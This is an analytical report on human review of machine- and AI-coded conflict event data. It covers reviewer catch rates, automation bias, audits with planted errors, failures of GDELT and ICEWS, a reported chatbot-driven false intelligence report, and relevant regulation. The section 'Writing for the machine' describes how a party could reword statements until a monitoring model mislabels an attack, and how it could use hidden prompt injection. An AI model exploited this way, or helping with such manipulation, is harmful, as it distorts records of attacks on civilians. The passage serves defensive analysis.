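Reviewers may be worst at catching systematic errors. A random mistake looks odd beside the correct labels around it. But if a model always mislabels one kind of event, its output is consistent, and a reviewer may mistake the pattern for a coding rule.

In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute showed that people can learn an AI's systematic errors. Volunteers classified images of simulated tissue samples, and some had help from an AI that always gave the wrong answer for one type of sample. Those volunteers often repeated the AI's mistake, and they kept making it when they later worked alone.

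This matters for random audits because a coder who can't see the model's label is not fully independent if they spend the rest of the week reviewing that model's output. The safest auditors are people who rarely see that output. However, Vicente and Matute's volunteers were new to the task, and a coder with years of experience is presumably harder to mislead.

Reviewers' own expectations may also affect which advice they accept. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. They did not find this effect in the experiment with civil servants. A similar tendency in conflict monitoring would lead a reviewer who trusts the army to question a label that blames soldiers and accept one that excuses them.

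Such a reviewer could introduce a bias that the model didn't have. In an invented example, a model labels 40 battles as attacks on civilians and 40 attacks on civilians as battles, so the totals are right. The reviewer catches 80% of the first kind of error but only 40% of the second, which leaves eight battles recorded as attacks and 24 attacks recorded as battles. Errors have fallen from 80 to 32, but the data now undercount attacks on civilians by 16. An organisation therefore needs to measure the catch rate separately for each direction of error, and ideally for each side in the conflict.

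### Evidence from humanitarian and military work

Humanitarian organisations already combine machine output with human checks, but none appears to publish the share of errors its staff catch. The material staff check varies considerably between organisations.

HDX Signals, an alert service run by the UN's humanitarian office, monitors datasets that include ACLED's and emails subscribers when a figure changes sharply. Software detects the change, and a language model helps write the summary. Staff review each alert before it goes out, but they don't recode the underlying events, so they would be unlikely to notice if a model had mislabelled those events earlier.

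The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre in Geneva uses software to help find reports of people fleeing their homes. Its analysts interpret the reports and estimate how many people moved. The centre publishes provisional figures during the year and validated ones in its annual report, so readers can see that a total has changed but not whether the software or an analyst made the original mistake.

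Signpost, an information service led by the International Rescue Committee, has tested an AI tool that drafts answers to questions from displaced people. A human moderator checks each draft for accuracy and safety before sending it. In principle, the organisation can compare the drafts with the messages sent, which would give it very good data on how often moderators catch errors. The messages are private, so the public cannot make that comparison.

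Other humanitarian analysts tag passages in reports by topic, such as food or shelter, sometimes starting from a model's suggestions. HumSet, a public collection of these passages released in 2022, contains the analysts' final tags. These can be used to train a new model, but they don't show how often analysts corrected a model's suggestions. To measure that, an organisation would need to store the suggestion, the reviewer's change and a later independent judgement for each passage.

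Reviewers have a better chance to use outside evidence when they check satellite damage assessments. Analysts at UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, compare images of buildings before and after an attack, and the centre's maps often carry a warning that nobody has verified the results on the ground. A second analyst looking at the same image may miss the same damage, for instance to walls that a roof hides, but a visit or a photograph from the street can show whether those walls are damaged.

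A recent military case shows what can happen when nobody checks the evidence until late. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive, describes an intelligence report from spring 2026, during the war with Iran, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military planned to intercept the ship. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which relays CNN's reporting, adds that aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

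An analyst at US Special Operations Command had given the chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format military officials trust, according to the news agency Report (2026). The officials stopped the operation by examining how the report was produced. Readers who saw only the finished document had much less reason to doubt it.

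CNN's account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. It also describes only one error, which somebody caught, and nobody can calculate a catch rate from it without knowing how many false reports went unnoticed. But the sources' explanations are plausible and relevant. Some told CNN that AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that analysts might rely on its answers without checking the underlying information.

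### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who almost never find a target stop looking sooner because they expect the next image to be empty too.

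These percentages come from image searches and won't carry over to event coding, which involves reading news reports. But a reviewer who has accepted 49 correct records in a row has a similar reason to skim the fiftieth. Improving a model can therefore lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 1,000 records and reviewers catch 80% of them, leaving 40. A better model makes only 20 errors, but reviewers now catch half, leaving 10, so the data are still better even though the reviewers have become less useful.

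The reviewers' own mistakes then matter more. If they wrongly change 2% of the correct labels, they will introduce about 20 errors into the better model's 980 correct records while fixing only ten, leaving the dataset less accurate than it was before review. In the older model's 800 correct records, the same 2% rate introduces 16 errors, far fewer than the 160 they fix.

This is a reason to send reviewers a queue in which errors are common. Mistral's referred cases in Cameroon were wrong 44% of the time, so a reviewer who worked through them would find errors often and have good reason to stay alert. The problem is most severe for a very accurate model with a dangerous but uncommon error, such as recording a massacre as a battle. AfroConfliBERT made this kind of error once in 1,000 Cameroonian events. A reviewer reading 50 events an hour would spend 20 hours checking all 1,000 for that one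 mistake, and might well miss it.

### Designing the review task

Many organisations ask reviewers to approve a completed record. They could instead have reviewers code the event before seeing the model's label. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but didn't eliminate it. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

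Recording an answer first can also make people too attached to it. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) found that those who had to commit to a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. If a reviewer and a model disagree, it may therefore be better to have someone else settle the case than to ask the reviewer to reconsider.

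Coding a record before seeing the model's label normally takes longer than checking the label. If checking takes four minutes and coding takes six, a reviewer can check 600 records or code 400 in 40 hours. Suppose the model is wrong in 20% of records. A reviewer who sees the labels and catches 50% of the errors fixes 60. A reviewer who codes first and catches 85% fixes 68. In this example, coding first fixes more errors whenever it raises the catch rate above 75%.

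The extra time may be much smaller. Gu and colleagues' coders took 271 seconds without suggestions and 260 with them on the expert-built sets. At that ratio, coding first would be worthwhile if it raised a 50% catch rate to just over 52%. An organisation could also hide the model's suggestions only for the fields where a wrong one does the most harm. The reviewer might code the event type and attacker without suggestions, then check the model's date and country.

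An organisation has to measure the catch rate to know whether its review works, and the most direct way is to plant errors. Airport scanners similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A monitoring organisation could take records with trusted labels, change some of the labels and mix the records into the normal queue. If reviewers correct 30 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 87%.

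That estimate can also be used to work out how many real errors are left. If reviewers corrected 45 real errors in the same queue, the model probably made about 60 (45 ÷ 0.75), and about 15 are still there. This only works if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Obvious errors, such as a peaceful march changed into an airstrike, will inflate the catch rate. It is better to copy mistakes the model has made, in both directions and for each side in the conflict.

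Planting errors also helps by making errors less rare. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. A team could begin each shift with ten practice records, half of them wrong, and show the answers immediately. Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, but not which records contain them. Somebody also has to remove every planted label before publication.

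A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 40 of 100 errors. If their misses are independent, only 16 errors will get past both. But suppose every reviewer misses the same 20 errors, because the only available report repeats the army's account, and each independently misses a quarter of the other 80. One reviewer still misses 40, but two together now miss 25, and three miss about 21. Adding reviewers can't bring the number below 20, but checking a different source might.

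The second reader should therefore not see the first reader's answer, and should have different knowledge where possible. For a killing in western Cameroon, someone who knows the local armed groups and someone who knows ACLED's codebook would make a better pair than two people with the same training. Few organisations can do this for every record, so they could reserve it for possible attacks on civilians.

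There is less evidence for rotating reviewers. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more of them after the first half-hour. This supports short sessions and regular changes of task, but not assigning reviewers to a new country every month, say from Cameroon to Myanmar, which would waste the local knowledge that may have helped them catch errors. A reviewer could instead alternate between checking and original coding within the same region, which would also give them a break from the model's labels.

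Explanations from the model don't reliably help reviewers catch its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. With conflict events, the models' stated reasons rarely mentioned the edit that had changed their answer. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps only if it lets a person check the answer. By that standard, a link to the sentence that says the victims were unarmed is more useful than a paragraph about why the event counts as an attack on civilians. The reviewer still has to read the rest of the report, since the model may have picked the only sentence that supports a wrong label.

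The simplest change may be to make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy. If reviewers have to select the event type in every case, accepting the model's label takes as much effort as changing it. An "unclear from this report" option lets them send a case onward without inventing an answer. Judging reviewers by the number of records they finish also encourages them to agree with the model, because corrections take longer, and correcting the record of a difficult killing may take an afternoon of phone calls.

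## What happens when nobody checks the output

Programs were turning news stories into event data decades before language models could, and two large projects released the data without anyone checking individual records. Their history is the best evidence of what happens without review. The software counted some events many times and recorded others that never happened, and some of those errors reached published analysis.

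### GDELT and ICEWS

*Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) tested GDELT and the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), maintained by the defence company Lockheed Martin. Both programs analysed each sentence separately to identify who did what to whom. If an article recalled an old massacre, they could therefore record it as a new one, because the sentence describing the killing might not give the date.

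The team started with GDELT's 431,549 protest records up to July 2014, of which 344,481 had a working link to an article. Filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 records, and only 49.5% of those described a real protest. Overall, they concluded, 21% of the working links pointed to a true protest event. That doesn't mean GDELT invented the other 79%, since many of those articles repeated news of a protest already in the data. (The figures don't fit together exactly. Half of 113,932 is about 16% of the working links, so the 21% probably rests on a slightly different count.)

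ICEWS did much better. About 80% of its records with relevant keywords described protests, and fewer than 20% were duplicates.

Wang and colleagues also compared both datasets with a hand-coded list of protests in Latin America. The correlation with that list was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS, where 1 means that two counts rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated. Agreement improved when they counted by week or month instead of by day, and during large surges such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014. A dataset can therefore show a major wave of unrest but be nearly useless for finding out what happened on a particular day.

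GDELT matched words against dictionaries at the time, whereas a language model can read the whole article, so these error rates don't carry over to current systems. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on a regularly updated dataset coded by a language model. The available evidence is indirect:

- POLECAT, the machine-coded successor to ICEWS, held 2.23 million records for January 2018 to July 2024. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) kept only about 556,000 of them, because the rest named no actor, or one actor and no target. Some of the discarded records may describe real events, but they can't show who attacked whom. POLECAT stopped receiving updates in 2024, according to HCSS's *GENOME* (2026), which presents a new dataset built with language models.
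- *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) describes a dataset of violence in Colombia that language models extracted from news articles. Only 5.9% to 10.2% of its events matched a record in the database of Colombia's Center for Historical Memory, and the matches covered 11.5% to 19.8% of the Center's events. The model may have found many attacks that the Center lacks, or recorded many that never took place, or described the same attacks too differently to match. The overlap can't show which.
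- Duplicates are still a problem. In Gu and colleagues' tests on terrorism reports, even the best automated method reproduced little more than half of the experts' groups of documents.

### Automated and researcher-led data

In 2023 Clionadh Raleigh, Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke compared GDELT and ICEWS with ACLED and UCDP, and concluded that automated data were not a valid source on conflict. Raleigh founded ACLED, and Kishi and Linke have also worked on it. In *Measurement Sophistry* (2025), Öberg objects that the three had no independent record of what had happened and used ACLED as the baseline. Öberg directs UCDP, which the comparison also criticised, so he has an interest in the dispute too.

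Some of the machine errors that Raleigh and colleagues list are obvious without any baseline. GDELT coded a story about the protection of cows in India as the use of conventional military force. ICEWS recorded 25 events in June 2019 in which the United States and Iran fought with artillery and tanks in Washington, DC, when the two governments had only been in a "war of words". It also coded a story about Simba Chikore, an airline executive, as a hijacking or abduction in a place called Chikore. Anyone who read these records would have deleted them. But Raleigh and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate failure, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

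The difference in size between GDELT and ACLED is also a poor measure of error. *CEHA* (2024), which introduces a small hand-labelled dataset on the Horn of Africa, lists 563 million events in GDELT and 1.3 million in ACLED. Duplicates inflate GDELT's total, but GDELT also goes back further and includes diplomacy and cooperation.

Semnani and colleagues report that ACLED's quality team reviewed 1,265 randomly chosen events against the codebook and found five (0.4%) with the wrong event type, 12 with an inaccurate location and 32 with a missing actor. ACLED was checking its own data, and a record can follow the codebook perfectly while repeating a false report. Even so, those weaknesses are too small to explain the contrast with GDELT, where half the filtered records weren't protests.

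Researcher-led datasets can still disagree widely. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP recorded 28. Raleigh and colleagues blame UCDP's definitions, which exclude much of the violence by unnamed gangs. However, UCDP's total for Mexico that year was 18,812 deaths, more than twice ACLED's total of roughly 8,300. UCDP had recorded the violence but put nearly all the deaths in categories other than attacks on civilians. Checking more records would not close this gap, because both groups of coders were following their rules.

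### How an error spreads

The best-documented failure is a false surge in events caused by duplicate records. In April 2014 the jihadist group Boko Haram kidnapped 276 girls from a school in Chibok, Nigeria. As the story spread around the world, GDELT recorded it as hundreds of additional kidnappings. Its software checked for duplicates only within the 15 minutes in which an event first appeared. Nemkova notes that a single event can also fill several rows, one for each pair of actors and each event code.

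The US news site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT data to report that kidnappings in Nigeria were rising steeply. It also mapped an unusual number around the capital, because GDELT had assigned reports that said only "Nigeria" to the centre of the country. The site later apologised. This is all documented, but any effect on decisions by governments or aid agencies is a guess. UNICEF has used GDELT in its Horizon Scan, which looks for countries where humanitarian needs may soon grow, but there seems to be no public account of a false surge changing the result.

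| Error | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates create a false surge | GDELT multiplied reports of the Chibok kidnapping, and a news site reported a national trend | An agency or government acts on the surge |
| A wrong actor enters a forecast | Models often misidentify armed groups they haven't seen before, and forecasters use event data | The forecast understates the danger from one side |
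| A missed attack lowers a district's priority | Machine-coded and human-coded data both miss attacks, and aid agencies use event data for planning | The district gets less help |

When a model attributes an attack to the wrong group, the harm depends on the decision being made with the data. Suppose soldiers in a district attack civilians 24 times in six months, and a model attributes six of those attacks to rebels. A forecast that carries the monthly average forward will predict three attacks a month by soldiers instead of four, and one more by rebels than it should. The total is still right, so the error doesn't affect an agency deciding whether to send a medical team. But an agency negotiating safe passage may spend its time persuading the wrong commander.

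A missed attack matters most when an agency ranks places. Suppose it can fund five districts and chooses those with the most recorded attacks. A district with 12 attacks would come fourth, but a filter discards five of the reports, so the district drops to sixth and gets no funding. Agencies normally consider hunger, displacement and access as well, so one missing record will rarely change the decision. The risk is greater when missed attacks are concentrated in one area, for example because the model reads the local language badly.

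Errors could also enter later models through training. Muki and Owolabi's adapted models learned from records that ACLED's researchers had coded. If other developers train on records that no person has checked, their models will learn the mistakes in them, and two models may agree only because they learned the same mistakes. This is a safe inference, because training treats wrong labels the same as right ones.

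The clearest case of unchecked AI output nearly causing serious harm, the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, didn't involve event data.

### Writing for the machine

A party to a conflict could exploit a model whose labels depend on wording. In a hypothetical case, an army spokesman downloads the open-weight model that a monitoring group uses and drafts ten statements about a raid in which soldiers killed villagers. He runs them through the model until it labels one "battle", then releases that version. Local news sites copy the statement, and the monitoring system processes the copies. None of the sentences has to be false, because he can write that troops "engaged suspected fighters" and leave out that nobody found any weapons.

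Muki and Owolabi warn of an "exploitable vulnerability" of this kind, but they made all the edits themselves and describe no case of a government or armed group exploiting it. In their results, excusing phrases changed fewer labels than condemning ones, so a group might gain more by calling its enemy's attack "unprovoked" than by excusing its own.

Attributing a report to a source may also change a model's label. OLMo 2 changed its label in 22 of 60 Cameroonian tests with this kind of edit, compared with 2 of 15 neutral edits, but chance could explain the difference. AfroConfliBERT didn't change its label in any of its 60 tests. The tests counted every change of label, so they don't show how often an edit would produce the label a manipulator wanted.

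Besides adjusting its wording, a party could publish one claim through dozens of websites. A system with weak duplicate detection might count the copies as dozens of events or treat them as independent confirmation. The party could also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in web page text that a human visitor would never see.

People fall for propaganda too. Hart named disinformation and political control of the media as central challenges for ACLED, whose researchers read the reports themselves. ACLED has responded by building direct relationships with local journalists and monitoring groups, which is expensive, but these contacts can reveal incidents that the press distorts or omits.

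Automation makes it easier for a fighting party to reuse wording that has misled the model. A human coder who notices that every army statement uses the same phrase may start to distrust it, but an unchecked model will keep labelling those statements the same way. An organisation can reduce the risk by having a person review every event reported only by one of the fighting parties, whatever the model's confidence. It can also rewrite a sample of statements in neutral language and see whether the labels change.

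### The case for less review

Review uses time that could go to finding attacks nobody has recorded. If a model is 96% accurate and a reviewer reads 50 records an hour, they check 1,000 records in 20 hours, 40 of which contain errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors fixes 24. If they also wrongly change 2% of the correct labels, they add 19 new errors, for a net gain of five correct labels. If they had spent those 20 hours phoning contacts in districts without a working newspaper, they might have learned of ten attacks that appear in no dataset.

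These numbers are invented but plausible. Both domain-adapted models in Muki and Owolabi's study were more than 94% accurate. Sources are disappearing and funding is shrinking, so for many places the realistic choice may be between unchecked data and none.

Delay can also do harm. ACLED publishes every week and UCDP issues its main dataset once a year, while GDELT updates every 15 minutes. Some events are added even later, a problem that *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) examines. In Syria, the company Hala Systems ran a warning service called Sentry, which used spotters' sightings of military aircraft to predict where they might strike and alert people within minutes. If an editor had reviewed each warning first, people would have received it after the bombs fell. Event data are rarely that urgent, but aid workers sending a convoy in the morning can't use a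 record that appears next week.

There is also evidence that software can sometimes match human coders. Stundal, Bagozzi and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights Violations in Space*, studied attacks on civilians by the FARC, a Colombian rebel army, between 2002 and 2009. They compared ICEWS, which located events by machine, with UCDP's event dataset, for which people located them. Their benchmark was an archive kept by CINEP, a Colombian research centre that collects regional newspapers, victims' testimony and reports from other organisations.

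ICEWS agreed with CINEP on whether there had been at least one attack in 73.4% of 1,116 municipalities, and UCDP agreed with CINEP in 78.5%. After adjusting for chance, the agreement was in the range that statisticians call "fair" for both datasets. Both missed attacks, especially in the west and south, and a municipality's population and terrain helped explain the omissions. Statistical models built on the two datasets predicted CINEP's record about equally well.

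The spatial errors differed, however. ICEWS drew on more news sources and picked up violence in more places, while UCDP's coders located the events they recorded more accurately. The two sets of errors also clustered over different distances. Stundal and colleagues are inconsistent about which pattern was closer to CINEP's. Their main estimates point to ICEWS, but their discussion of additional results points to UCDP. Either way, someone studying a single province could get a different picture from each dataset despite their similar overall scores.

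The study's design favored the software. A municipality counted once whether ICEWS had recorded one attack there or 50, so the duplicates that Wang and colleagues found could not lower ICEWS's score. An attack with the wrong date also counted, provided it fell within the eight years. The result therefore supports using machine-coded data to map where a conflict has reached, but not to count attacks or follow them from month to month. It may not apply to other automated datasets, since earlier research that Stundal and colleagues cite found GDELT significantly less accurate than human-coded data because of problems with remote places.

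These arguments make a good case against having a person approve every record, particularly when the model is accurate and the staff are few, but a much weaker case against random audits. Muki and Owolabi could report accuracy above 94% only because ACLED's researchers had already labelled the events. An organisation that stopped checking altogether could not tell whether its model was still that accurate after a new militia appeared. An error rate of 3% to 6% is also around 7 to 14 times the rate of wrong event types in ACLED's own check, although the two figures come from different kinds of test.

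An organisation that needs to publish quickly can still review its records by releasing them immediately, marking them as unreviewed and checking them during the following week, as ACLED does with its automated tags for Ukraine.

### Which uses can tolerate unchecked data

Whether unchecked data are good enough depends largely on whether somebody will read the original reports before acting. If somebody does, a false record wastes a little time, but if the decision is based on the record alone, the mistake may go unnoticed.

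| Use | Are unchecked records good enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An internal alert telling an analyst to look at a district | Yes | The analyst reads the reports before doing anything |
| Spotting a large national surge | Usually, once duplicates are gone | Wang and colleagues found that datasets agreed better during large surges |
| Advising a convoy about a road | For a warning, but not for an all-clear | A detour costs hours, and a missed ambush can cost lives |
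| Comparing districts or months | Only with random audits | Missed events and duplicates vary between places and over time |
| Assessing an asylum claim | No | A wrong record can count against someone who has little chance to correct it |
| Attributing an attack to an armed group | No | A false accusation can provoke retaliation, and a false exoneration can protect the perpetrator |

False alarms are tolerable in a system used only for internal alerts, because an analyst can catch them by reading the reports. But if the system fails to flag a massacre, the analyst has no reason to open the reports, so the organisation still needs to read a random sample of those the system did not flag.

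Attribution requires much more than a correct label. UN human rights investigators usually require "reasonable grounds to believe" that a group was responsible, which they establish by comparing witness accounts, images and other material. They can use an event record as a starting point. A model's confidence score of 0.95 is not further evidence, because it describes how the model processed a news report, not how the reporter learned who fired.

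Muki and Owolabi argue that models which record too many attacks on civilians at least keep possible violations visible, while models that wrongly treat state violence as legitimate benefit the side that controls information. That is a fair reason to worry more about the second error when the purpose is accountability. But for a mediator trying to maintain a ceasefire, a false report that one side has massacred civilians may be just as dangerous.

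Unchecked data also tend to spread into other documents. An analyst pastes an alert into a briefing, a colleague copies the figure into a funding request, and by then nothing shows that a program produced it. A column in the dataset stating whether and when a person reviewed each record would be more likely to stay with the data than a warning on a website. Users could then filter for reviewed records.

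### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or ignore an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

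Most conflict monitoring falls outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain systems for policing, border control, asylum and access to public benefits, but not the coding of conflict events. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that helps an asylum authority examine applications would normally count as high-risk, but it is less clear whether one that only summarises violence in an applicant's home country would. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

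Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but generally doesn't specify how much review is needed. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. With some exemptions, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. So legislators can specify an amount of review when they consider an error serious enough.

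The UN system's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which apply to UN organisations, call for human oversight and state that, as a rule, AI must not make life-and-death decisions or others that affect people's fundamental rights. They don't explain whether labelling an event needs the same protection when the label feeds into such a decision.

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, published data responsibility guidelines in 2021 that deal mainly with handling data safely and ethically. Its Centre for Humanitarian Data has also organised outside reviews of predictive models before agencies use them. These reviews can find a badly designed model, but they won't detect one that gets worse six months into use.

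The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a policy on its own use of AI in 2024 and has long argued that people must keep control over decisions to use force, but neither the policy nor the argument is about the accuracy of conflict datasets.

None of these humanitarian texts appears to specify what share of event records a person should check, how many errors reviewers should catch or how often an organisation should audit its model. A monitoring group that committed to checking 200 random records a month and publishing the error rate for each region would go further than any of them.
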